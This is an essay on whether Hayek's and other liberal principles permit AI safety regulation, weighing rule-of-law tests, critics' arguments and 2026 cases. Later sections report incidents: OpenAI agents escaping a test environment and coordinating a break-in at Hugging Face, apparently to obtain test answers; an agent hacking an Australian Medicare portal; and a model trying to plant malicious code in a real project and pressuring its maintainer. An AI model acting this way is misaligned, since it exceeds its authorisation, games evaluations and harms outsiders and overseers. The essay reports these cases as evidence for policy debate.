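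Some knowledge about danger is not scattered in this way. A few doctors can establish that phosphorus fumes destroy match workers' jaws, and the finding is true in every match factory. Similarly, the developer of a new AI model and a few outside testers have most of the knowledge about what it can do in a test, so a regulator could demand it from them. The benefits that people would lose under a restriction are much harder to discover, because they depend on what millions of users would have done with the model. Hayek did not draw this distinction for AI, but his argument suggests it. Critics of AI rules rely mostly on the difficulty of discovering the lost benefits.

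### The Highway Code

Chapter 6 of *The Road to Serfdom* distinguishes laws from orders. Under the rule of law, the government acts only by rules fixed and announced beforehand. Hayek compares such rules to the Highway Code, which governs how people drive but lets them choose where to go. Under central planning, the government would have to decide how many pigs farmers should raise, how many buses should run, which coal mines should operate and what shoes should cost. General principles can't settle these questions for long, so officials would have to keep choosing between the interests of different groups.

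Hayek gives an economic and a moral argument for general rules. The economic argument, which builds on the knowledge problem, is that people can use what they know about their own circumstances only if they can predict what the state will do. A company can sensibly start building a secure laboratory now if it knows next year's safety standard, but not if an official will decide next year what to require of it. Hayek (1971), in *Principles or Expediency?*, describes liberty as a condition in which people may use their own knowledge for their own purposes, restrained only by universal rules.

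Hayek's moral argument is that lawmakers can be impartial only if they do not know whom a rule will help. If they know a rule will enrich one company and close another, they are choosing between the two.

Hayek says that building regulations and factory laws may be wise or unwise, but they do not conflict with liberal principles if they are meant to be permanent and do not favour or harm particular people. He admits that the line between a general rule and an order is hard to draw in practice. Every new rule has immediate effects on people whom the lawmakers could name, and the more the lawmakers base the rule on those effects, the more it resembles an order. He also distrusts laws that require whatever is "fair" or "reasonable", because they leave the outcome to whoever applies them.

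Pollution is a difficult case. Vlad Tarko, writing in the journal Cosmos + Taxis (2026), thinks a society may reasonably want to target the firms that pollute most, although he sees this as a departure from the rule of law. The departure need not be large. Under a charge of $50 per tonne of soot, a mill that emits 1,000 tonnes pays $50,000 and a bakery that emits one tonne pays $50. Both pay the same rate, and Hayek's footnote allows such a charge. Hayek would object to a law that named the mill or described its target so narrowly that only the mill fitted.

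### Matches, permits and officials

In chapter 15 of *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek judges economic laws in two steps. He first asks whether a measure is of a kind that a free system allows. If it is not, the state must reject it, even if it is the only way to achieve a desirable end. If it is, he compares its costs and benefits. Hayek cares more about what a government does than about how much it does, because an inactive government that does the wrong things can harm a market more than a busy one that does the right things.

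General regulations pass the first step if they set conditions that everybody who engages in an activity must meet. Hayek's example is a law that bans phosphorus matches for health reasons, or allows them only with certain precautions. He says no general principle can settle whether such a law is good, because that depends on its costs and benefits. He expects few regulations to pass this second step, arguing that people almost always underestimate the costs and that nobody can fully count the new developments a regulation prevents.

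Officials who enforce safety laws need some discretion. They may have to slaughter a farmer's cattle to stop a disease from spreading, or pull down houses to stop a fire. Hayek accepts such discretion if an independent court can decide whether the measure was necessary for the law's purpose. He does not insist that an elected assembly write every detail of the rules. In his view, an agency that publishes its own rules in advance and follows them respects the rule of law better than one with vague powers from the legislature.

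Hayek is more suspicious of permits. He writes that free people used to boast that they needed nobody's permission as long as they obeyed the known law. He rules out any system in which officials decide who may supply a product, in what quantity or at what price. But he thinks only people with certain intellectual and moral qualities should be allowed to sell poisons or firearms. Everyone who meets the published conditions must then have a right to a permit, and courts must enforce that right. An official could not turn down a qualified gun dealer because the town already had enough gun shops. In a footnote, Hayek regrets having treated the subject so lightly. After finishing the chapter, he read a book on licensing in the United States and came to see the practice as a threat to the country's economic future.

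Hayek thinks that whether employers should be strictly liable for industrial accidents, meaning liable even when they were not negligent, is probably a matter of expediency more than principle, provided that people can predict the consequences from a general rule. He was discussing employers and workers, who have a contract with each other, but the passage suggests that he would have judged Weil's proposal for AI developers mainly by its effects.

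Hayek also accepts that even the most fundamental principles of a free society may have to give way temporarily in an emergency, such as war, that threatens its long-term liberty. When the state infringes particular people's rights in the public interest, as when it takes someone's land, he wants a rule to define the exception, a court to review it and the state to compensate those people in full. He would set the compensation high, partly to ensure that the public gain clearly exceeds the loss. An AI company singled out for an emergency shutdown might therefore have a better claim to compensation under Hayek's principles than under Nozick's, which would deny it compensation if it could still earn a normal living. The company would still have to show that it had a legitimate expectation of running a dangerous system.

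### Effects on neighbours

Hayek writes in *The Constitution of Liberty* that the use of one piece of land often affects the land next to it, so the law should not let owners use or abuse their property without limit. He generalises the idea in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, a three-volume work from the 1970s, where he describes rules of just conduct as mostly prohibitions that protect a domain in which each person may make his own decisions. On this view, harm to a neighbour matters when it encroaches on that domain.

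This leaves open which effects count as encroachment. In a passage Tarko quotes, Hayek says that hardly any action leaves other people unaffected, so Mill's distinction between actions that affect only oneself and those that affect others has "not proved very useful". Hayek asks instead whether an action interferes with another person's reasonable expectations. By this standard, the translator who lost her customers to AI has no complaint, because nobody can reasonably expect to keep customers for ever. A hospital patient can reasonably expect that a software experiment elsewhere will not switch off her ventilator. But if AI-assisted attacks on hospitals became routine, patients might come to expect them, and it would be perverse if they lost their protection as a result.

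Some readers think Hayek's later work condemns most safety regulation. Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, argues that Hayek's principles generally exclude rules requiring people to take specific actions to achieve specific results. He quotes the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, where Hayek says the majority's powers should not extend to "positive prescriptions of what the individuals must do".

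This is hard to reconcile with the precautions that Hayek had accepted for matches, buildings and electricity. One way to do so is to read a safety rule as a conditional prohibition. A law that requires match factories to have ventilation forbids people to make matches without it, but doesn't require anyone to make matches. However, one could reword almost any order to an industry in this way. A more informative test is whether the rule protects other people's domains or serves some aim that officials have for the industry.

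Tarko also argues that Hayek came to prefer common law, which judges develop case by case, for dealing with the problems that inventions cause. On this reading, legislators should not change the rules just because they dislike how someone has used the freedom the old rules gave him. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, a review of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, points out that judge-made law can develop badly, and that deliberate legislation may then be the only practical remedy. Case-by-case law is also weak against catastrophe, because an injured person usually has to bring the first case.

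### Tests for a permissible rule

These passages yield seven tests for a rule against a dangerous activity:

1. The rule limits how people do something and does not fix prices or quantities. Chapter 3 of *The Road to Serfdom* makes this distinction when it allows restrictions on poisons.
2. People know the rule before they act. Chapter 6 requires the state to announce its rules beforehand, and chapter 14 of *The Constitution of Liberty* adds that laws must never be retrospective and should be as certain as possible.
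3. The rule treats everyone alike. Chapter 3 says that restrictions must affect all potential producers equally, and chapter 6 accepts factory laws that do not favour or harm particular people.
4. Officials have little discretion. Chapter 6 makes this essential to the rule of law, and chapter 15 of *The Constitution of Liberty* allows officials only as much as they need to apply a general rule.
5. An independent court can review what officials do. Chapter 15 would have the court ask whether the law required the action as well as whether the official had the power to take it.
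6. If the rule requires a permit, everyone who meets the conditions can claim one. This is Hayek's condition for permits to sell poisons and firearms, also in chapter 15.
7. The rule is worth its full cost, including the cost of the inventions it prevents. Chapter 3 asks this about poisons and chapter 15 asks it about matches.

The first six tests concern the kind of rule, so a rule that fails any of them is excluded however much good it would do. The seventh depends on evidence. None of the tests requires the harm to be certain, and the probability of a disaster matters only to the seventh, where a small chance of a very large loss could justify considerable burdens.

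### Block's dissent

Many libertarians think Hayek concedes far too much. Walter Block, in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom* (1996), calls him "lukewarm, at best" in his support for free markets. Block rejects limits on working hours because he thinks adults have a right to agree on whatever hours they like. He also dislikes Hayek's comparison of a liberal to a gardener tending a plant. Block considers this a central planner's way of thinking because people, unlike plants, have goals of their own.

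Block objects to the passage on smoke partly because the concept of an externality would justify almost any intervention. People who use soap, smile or put flowers in their windows benefit others without being able to charge for it, so by the same logic the state could subsidise all three. Hayek has a partial answer, because he calls for a substitute for competition only when the gap between private and social costs becomes important. But he does not say how large the gap must be, so a government that wanted to intervene could always call it important.

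Block also argues that the law can make factory owners answer for their smoke. The law will stop a man from dumping rubbish on his neighbour's lawn, but it may not stop him from burning the rubbish and letting the soot land there, because for many years it ignored this kind of trespass. Block therefore blames the government for failing to protect property, whereas Hayek saw a limit to what property law could do. He quotes Hayek's mentor, the economist Ludwig von Mises, who wrote that many countries had excused factories and railways from paying for such damage to avoid holding back industrialisation. A state that protected AI developers from lawsuits to encourage innovation would repeat that policy.

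In one respect, Block's remedy is harsher than the regulation he opposes. A legal limit on soot lets a mill emit some, but if every flake is a trespass, one stubborn neighbour could close the mill. Tracing the soot in a large town to the right chimney would also be difficult. With AI, Block's approach would give Hugging Face a strong claim for the break-in of July 2026. It would do nothing about a system that might cause a much larger disaster next year, unless creating the risk counted as a trespass, which strict libertarians usually deny.

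### An error that nobody can repeat

Hayek's strongest reason for keeping regulation rare is that it limits experiments. Tarko quotes his argument that a society gets the benefits of freedom only if it also allows freedom where some results seem undesirable, because nobody can foresee which developments will prove valuable. Suppose 20 companies each spend $10 million on a different new method, and no official can tell beforehand which will work. Eighteen fail, losing $180 million in total, and two find improvements worth $200 million each. Society has spent $200 million and gained $400 million.

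In this example, the losses are limited and people survive to learn from them. Hayek's discussion of experiments in chapter 15 concerns ordinary production, where both conditions usually hold. Asking what follows when they fail extends his argument.

Suppose that each experiment also has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. At 20 experiments a year, there would be 1,000 in 50 years, and if the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Trial and error could not correct such a mistake, because nobody would survive it, and earlier experiments would give little warning. The first 100 would pass without disaster about 90% of the time, so people would probably see five years of steady progress and conclude that the method was safe.

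Trial and error is still useful for AI, because most AI mistakes are recoverable. Developers learned something about containing their models from the attack on Hugging Face, and society could bear the harm it did. The extension therefore supports rules that keep mistakes small enough to learn from, such as a requirement to test dangerous models in isolation. It does not support a board that decides which models companies should build, since such a board would lose the benefits of experiment without necessarily reducing the danger.

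A follower of Hayek could reply that mistaken rules can also be hard to reverse. A worldwide ban might prevent the research that would have shown the danger to be imaginary, and it would leave no country with a different rule for comparison. People could also describe any unfamiliar technology as the one that must not go wrong. But a country that has banned something harmless can still repeal the ban, although it cannot recover everything lost to the delay.

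The hardest case would be a danger that only central direction of the AI industry could prevent. In chapter 15, Hayek says the state must reject measures of the wrong kind even when nothing else would work. But in chapter 14 he allows a free society to suspend its principles temporarily to preserve liberty in the long run, and extinction would end liberty as surely as defeat in war. A Hayekian could use this exception to justify emergency control of AI, but the control would have to be temporary, and the ability to build dangerous AI might be permanent.

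## The case that AI safety rules amount to planning

Hayek accepted some kinds of safety rule, but critics who cite him against AI rules argue that these rules are of a different kind. They say AI safety rules repeat the planner's mistake of believing that a few officials can know enough to direct something so complicated, and that the rules will eventually give officials a planner's power. They make this charge even though hardly anyone proposes that officials should decide how many AI models companies build or what they charge for them. They add that courts and general laws can already deal with harm from AI, so a country would lose little by doing without special rules.

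These critics object to a range of rules, from those on jobs and deepfakes to licences for frontier models, and most were not writing mainly about catastrophe. An argument that works well against one kind of rule may work badly against another.

### Early rules and bad guesses

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the knowledge problem at the centre of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that it "overwhelms any centralized economic system", because the people closest to the buyer have the useful information and the centre has none. This passage is about whole economies, but Andreessen later lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies, together with central planning and the precautionary principle, broadly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. He says that many such ideas derive from Communism. He therefore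 rejects rules against catastrophe too, although he never explains why testing a model for dangerous abilities would take the same knowledge as running an economy.

In an essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democracy, the economist John Cochrane asks whether an aeroplane safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Sooran quotes the passage in *Cochrane's Law*. Suppose the regulator had noticed that the sturdiest aeroplanes of the day had two sets of wings braced with wire, and had made this design compulsory. The rule might have saved a few pilots, but it would also have outlawed the single-winged metal airliners that later made flying safe. Cochrane thinks that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political effects of a major invention, and that historians still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution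 helped or hindered democracy. His essay is mostly about such effects, and only indirectly about catastrophe.

James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, wrote *Rules for Robots* in 2023 about AI regulation of every kind, from privacy to existential risk. He borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, to describe rules that officials adopt before they understand the problem or know whether there is one. He complains that people who want a federal AI agency, licences for advanced models or an international body like the nuclear inspectorate seldom say exactly what would go wrong without these proposals or how the proposals would work.

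An early guess may also be hard to correct, a problem that Dickinson (2026) calls ossification in *Law Proofing the Future*. American agencies must follow so many procedures to change a rule, and run such a risk of being sued, that they often leave the old one in place and govern through guidance documents and informal enforcement. Suppose that in 2023 Congress had required every developer to filter a chatbot's answers before customers saw them. By 2026 small companies might still have been paying for the filters, which would not have protected Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it had no customers. Dickinson writes about technology-specific laws in general, and discusses defamation by chatbots, deepfakes and manipulative website design.

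*The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), which takes its title from Hayek's last book, answers an essay by Acemoglu in favour of broad regulation of AI's social and economic harms. It compares the global production chain behind AI to that of the pencil in Leonard Read's story, which no single person knows how to make. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that a ministry could run the AI industry, but a safety rule can require much less knowledge. An inspector can find lead in a pencil's paint without knowing how to fell a cedar, and a rule against lead paint doesn't dictate how the rest of the pencil is made.

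### What developers don't know

Developers do not know which designs are safe either. OpenAI knew far more about its own models in July 2026 than any official did, and the models still escaped from its test environment. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, people have reason to doubt both a regulator's instructions on how to build it and a company's assurance that it will not hurt strangers. Sooran sums up Cochrane's position as a law that governments should not regulate a new technology until they have enough experience to understand its full impact. While governments wait for that experience, outsiders bear the consequences of what nobody foresaw.

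The critics' best answer is that a regulator's mistake binds every company, whereas companies choosing for themselves can make different mistakes. If ten companies each try a different way of making a model more useful, and each method has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%, compared with 20% if a planner picks one method for everyone.

Variety is less helpful when a single failure can cause a disaster. Suppose the ten companies must also judge whether they can contain their models, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company is wrong is about 40%. A regulator might do no better, and one that made every company use the same faulty safeguard could do worse.

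Regulators' ignorance is a stronger objection to rules that prescribe a design than to rules that help gather information. An official can require developers to test a model's hacking skills and report the results without knowing beforehand what they will find. The tests would also produce the kind of evidence that Broughel wants regulators to rely on. Someone still has to choose the tests and may choose badly. A useless test wastes money and may give false confidence, but unlike a bad design rule, it doesn't forbid a better design.

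### Caution, capture and censorship

The second argument, which Mill's warning about preventive power anticipates, is about what happens to a power after the state acquires it. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* argues that an agency always has a reason to be stricter than it should be. If an official approves a model that later helps an attacker, everybody knows whom to blame, but if she rejects one that would have helped find a new drug, the patients never learn what they missed. The article's main target is any single federal standard for AI. Its author would rather have Congress stop the states from restricting AI and give federal agencies no new power over it.

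Large companies may also turn regulation to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. A fixed compliance cost is enough to give them an edge. If a rule costs $20 million a year to follow, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $25 million spends 80%. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

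Cochrane thinks that capture explains real regulation better than the textbook story of governments correcting market failures. He writes that when the United States deregulated telephones, airlines and trucking, the predicted harm to consumers did not appear, but it became clear how much the old rules had held back competition. He sees the same motive in AI. In a 2026 podcast for the Cato Institute, *AI Must We Act Now*, he describes a company that badly wants to keep newcomers from building on its ideas because it has spent $100 billion on a model that will soon be out of date.

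In another essay for a16z, his investment firm, Andreessen compares the AI debate with the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling drink illegally. He expects the companies that would profit from AI rules to win, with sincere campaigners helping a few of them form a cartel. His suspicion had some basis, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing system for advanced models. According to The Daily Economy, the founder of Hugging Face objected that this would be like requiring a licence to write code.

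Cochrane also worries about censorship. He regards chatbots as a way of spreading knowledge. If a regulator must approve each model before release, he expects officials to begin by asking it who won the 2020 election, or what happened at Tiananmen Square. The podcast is mainly about a statement on AI and jobs, but this objection applies directly to some rules against catastrophe, because people who fear catastrophe have also proposed such approval.

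Cochrane also says that nobody who wants such approval has identified a market failure. Ball has identified one, at least for catastrophic misuse, because a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs several times what the company is worth. This meets Cochrane's first condition for regulating, though it does not show that approval is the right remedy.

The support of large companies also does not prove that a rule is bad. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition whether or not alcohol was harmful. Companies can also capture a government that regulates very little, for example by persuading it to protect them from lawsuits. The risk of censorship depends heavily on how broad the officials' power is. An official who may test only whether a model can help to build a biological weapon has no authority to test what it says about elections. Critics would reply that officials usually broaden the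 powers they are given, and in 2026 they could point to a recent example.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

Anthropic let American national-security agencies use its Claude models, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a court opinion. In January, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he declared that Claude was a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

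Judges have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

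The dispute supports the critics' view of preventive power. In 2018, Congress passed the procurement law behind the appeals court's ruling to keep security risks out of government systems. Eight years later, the department used it against an American company that had refused to change its contract terms. But the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk, so the critics' reading depends partly on whether the dissenting judge was right.

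The dispute is weaker evidence against AI safety rules in particular, because no such rule was involved. The government wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use AI, and it would have had the same power if nobody had proposed a safety law. It was also acting as a customer, and customers can normally choose another supplier. But the label goes further than choosing another supplier, because it also covers Claude in systems that contractors run for the department.

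### A review that companies may refuse

In June 2026, an executive order asked developers to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

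Officials settled the framework's details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described it as unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to the text. As his title indicates, Conner thinks the review already works like a licence.

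A company that has watched the government blacklist a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. The framework's secrecy is also a problem, because Hayek wanted people to know the rules before they acted, and a start-up that cannot read the framework does not know what the government will ask of it.

### Ball's case for setting the limits first

Ball cites the Anthropic dispute as a reason for classical liberals to support a few AI rules. He expects the national-security agencies to try to take control of frontier AI once they understand what it can do, and to keep it for themselves and whomever they consider worthy. This would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the science and economic growth he expects from AI.

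Many libertarians share this fear. Ball says that most have responded by denying that catastrophic risks exist, and that their denials have become more elaborate as the risks have become clearer. He thinks this delays the state's involvement a little at best. In his view, officials who had always taken the danger seriously would write the rules after a serious attack, and few of them would care much about limiting the state. He wants sceptics of government to define its role now, while they still have some influence, and to put private institutions between the state and the developers.

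The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also recommends acting early to avoid something worse, but its remedy is for governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. A hospital that has repaired its software and can run on paper for a week is safer whichever model an attacker uses. The paper argues that governments that neglect resilience may later have to try to stop dangerous AI from spreading at all, which would be more burdensome and less effective because safety would depend on a single chokepoint.

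One of Ball's readers feared that a government review before any catastrophe had happened would be the overreach Ball warns against. A light check under one president might become full control under another. Ball's strategy depends on whether written limits hold, and the Anthropic case is not encouraging. Congress had required the secretary to give notice and a chance to respond, and Anthropic says he skipped both. If the full court lets the ruling stand, sceptics will have more reason to think security agencies can get around a carefully written law.

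But the state intervenes in AI even without such a law. The 2018 act at least gave Anthropic a basis for a court challenge. A developer would find it harder to prove that officials had exceeded their role under the unpublished framework.

### Central control within the AI safety movement

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have favoured central control. Toner thinks critics are right about this part of the AI safety movement, and her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom imagines humanity drawing inventions from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation. He concludes that only constant surveillance of everyone in the world would give civilisation a general ability to survive such a technology. Toner allows that he may have been exploring the idea rather than recommending it, but she finds the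 same attitude in much of the movement.

She replies that if truly black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. Many dangerous inventions are more likely to be grey, meaning their danger depends on the society that uses them. People who treat every grey ball as black tend to forget how much harm worldwide surveillance would do if the urn contained no black balls.

Toner's other examples are closer to current policy. Many people in AI safety long assumed that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, because a few projects could coordinate more easily and governments could watch them more closely. A single project comes nearest to what Hayek meant by planning, since whoever ran it would decide what the most powerful AI was for. Toner also mentions attempts to keep dangerous technology in few hands, and the habit of asking people for their "theory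 of victory", a fixed end state to work towards. For several months in 2023, licensing the training of frontier models was the standard recommendation among people worried about existential risk. Toner helped run two workshops that August on how licensing might work, and the organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least at the time.

Toner says she does not really have solutions, but she names some policies that fit Postrel's idea of dynamism. Disclosure rules for companies and protections for whistleblowers let other people judge the danger for themselves. Independent auditors can make a company's promises more believable. Openly published models let many people test and study AI, although Toner would want a precautionary delay before companies publish the most advanced ones. She also favours developing technologies that defend against the dangers of other technologies.

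She does not think freedom to experiment is enough. It is no use to people who are dead or have lost all control over their future, so she counts a catastrophe caused by AI as a threat to dynamism. She thinks a world that avoided catastrophe by concentrating power would also have failed, and she reports that more of the movement's members now see massive control from the top as a danger.

The charge of planning fits a single worldwide project much better than it fits a duty to publish test results. Critics can still object that an office that receives reports will soon ask for the power to act on them, but that objection would apply to almost any safety law, including the restrictions on phosphorus matches that Hayek was willing to accept.

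### Leaving it to the courts

The third argument is that general law already forbids most of what people fear from AI. "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm," Dickinson writes. He thinks legal changes in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". He says people have repeatedly marveled at an invention, then feared it, then passed laws against it. The Catholic Church, for example, praised printing as a "divine art" before coming to see the press as a threat.

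One advantage of general law is that it does not go out of date with each new AI model. A law against breaking into other people's computers applies whether the intruder is a teenager or an AI system. General law also gives large companies less opportunity to write rules that suit them. Cochrane concludes his essay, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, by urging Americans to remain "a government of rights, not of permissions" and to deal with problems as they occur.

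Some opponents of regulation trust existing law less. Ball says it is often confusing, overbroad or outdated. He especially dislikes the prospect of judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms, which is where he thinks American injury law is heading. A developer that wants to know its duties in advance might prefer a short published rule to the verdicts of juries in fifty states.

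The main weakness of relying on courts is that they learn from past cases. Cochrane writes that with earlier technologies "there has always been time to learn", and aviation supports this. Each crash killed a limited number of people, and investigators worked out what had gone wrong, so later aircraft were safer. But a court cannot reverse an engineered pandemic, and its lessons would come too late for the people who died. Judges can sometimes order someone to stop before any harm occurs, but only if somebody knows about the danger and brings them evidence, and a hospital patient has no way of knowing what an AI company is testing.

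Cochrane's own essay contains an awkward example. He believes that COVID-19 almost certainly came from an engineered virus, and says the research that needed regulating was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter germs to study how they might become more dangerous. The virus's origin is still disputed. But if he is right, the world learned what to regulate only after millions had died, and a rule made in advance, on incomplete evidence, would have been worth having.

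Other critics leave some room for such rules. The Daily Economy accepts regulation where someone demonstrably uses AI as a weapon of war or modifies it for crime, and it considers the control of nuclear weapons a success. This exception is narrow, since it doesn't cover a general-purpose model until someone puts it to such a use. Broughel goes further and accepts regulation where current law is inadequate and markets fail badly. He says that existential risks will probably need special and perhaps more aggressive measures, but he would give these risks priority only if someone has shown that the danger is large enough.

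## How certain a danger must be before the state may act

Nearly everyone in this dispute, like Broughel, wants some evidence of danger before the state acts, because a state that could act on any fear could forbid anything. They disagree about how strong the evidence has to be, and some ask for more than could exist for an unprecedented danger.

### Four standards of proof

Mill's phrase "definite risk" sets no minimum probability, but it does require an explanation of how someone's conduct exposes other people to harm.

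The law of self-defence is stricter. In most American states, a person may use force if he reasonably believes that someone is about to attack him unlawfully and that force is necessary to stop it. He may be mistaken, perhaps because the gun was a toy, as long as a reasonable person in his place would have believed the same. Libertarians who regard every regulation as a use of force have a reason to hold regulation to this standard.

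An economist would consider a rule worth having if it prevents more expected damage than it costs, however unlikely the disaster. But this test requires someone to estimate the disaster's probability.

Supporters of the precautionary principle hold that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to delay action when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. Its strongest form requires developers to prove that an activity is safe before starting it. Broughel agrees with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that the principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European rules on genetically modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years and led to many deaths in poor countries.

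In a smaller example, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack on the company, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to an openly published model that they could run themselves.

### One danger and four verdicts

Suppose a company is about to test a powerful new model, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the model will escape and cause failures that kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. The state could require a more secure test site, which would cost $200 million and remove 90% of the risk. Or it could ban such tests for a year, which would lose $20 billion in benefits.

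| Standard | Secure test site | One-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Definite risk | Yes, if there is specific evidence that such models escape | Probably not, because of the cost |
| Self-defence | No | No |
| Expected harm | Yes | No |
| Strong precaution | Yes | Yes, until the company proves the model safe |

Neither measure is justified under the self-defence standard, because no reasonable person believes a disaster is about to happen when the odds are 9,999 to one against it. Under the expected-harm standard, the test site is justified because it prevents $900 million of expected damage at a cost of $200 million. The ban is not justified, because it costs $20 billion and prevents at most $1 billion of expected damage.

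Whether a risk meets Mill's standard depends on where the estimate comes from. If similar models have escaped from similar sites, the risk is definite in much the same way as the risk from a drunken policeman. A follower of Mill could call a risk of the same size speculative if the estimate came only from an argument about models that nobody has built.

People can sometimes agree on a measure without agreeing on the probability of disaster. The secure site is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above about one in 45,000, so someone who puts it at one in 100 and someone who puts it at one in 20,000 should both want the site. They would disagree about the ban, which makes sense only if the chance is above one in 500. This is one reason to ask for more evidence before a drastic measure than before a mild one. In criminal law, a police officer already needs much less evidence to question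 a suspect than a court needs to imprison him.

The self-defence standard also assumes that a victim can see the attack coming. In the Hugging Face case, California's attorney general says OpenAI reported learning that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If the developer did not know, no outsider could have reasonably believed that an attack was imminent, and a state that waited for such a belief would have acted too late.

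### Harm to outsiders in 2026

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 provide evidence that does not depend on forecasts. Hugging Face suffered the most. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some of its internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild part of its systems, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and advise users to change their access tokens.

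The company later found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said the incident did not affect customer data, though it may have meant only its own customers' data.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated among themselves over several days. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

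A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. In September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody believed "at this stage" that it had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes officials' emails and texts that reveal delays and worry inside the government. By Albanese's account, the breach was an intrusion into public property that did little direct damage.

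The remaining incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up to make AI safer. In July, the institute was testing models' hacking abilities when some of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer (AISI, 2026). The institute says nobody was harmed, but it treats the incident as serious and has since strengthened its security and monitoring.

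In all three cases AI systems acted against outsiders without their consent, and in two of them they broke into other people's computers. Those break-ins were boundary crossings in Nozick's sense, so they don't raise the problem of how large a risk must be before it violates anyone's rights. The British case also suggests that moving dangerous tests from companies to the state would not by itself protect outsiders.

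### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, mainly over danger to people who don't use its chatbot. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to the chatbot's users, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

It has two legal bases. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure test sites and constant monitoring, then broke its own policies. The second is public nuisance, which covers activities that interfere with rights a whole community shares. Courts long ago applied it to people who stored gunpowder among houses, and could do so before any explosion.

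Critics who prefer general law to special AI rules can cite the nuisance claim as an example of a court being asked to prevent harm. The claim is far from certain to succeed, because American courts have disagreed, for instance in opioid lawsuits, about how far nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses.

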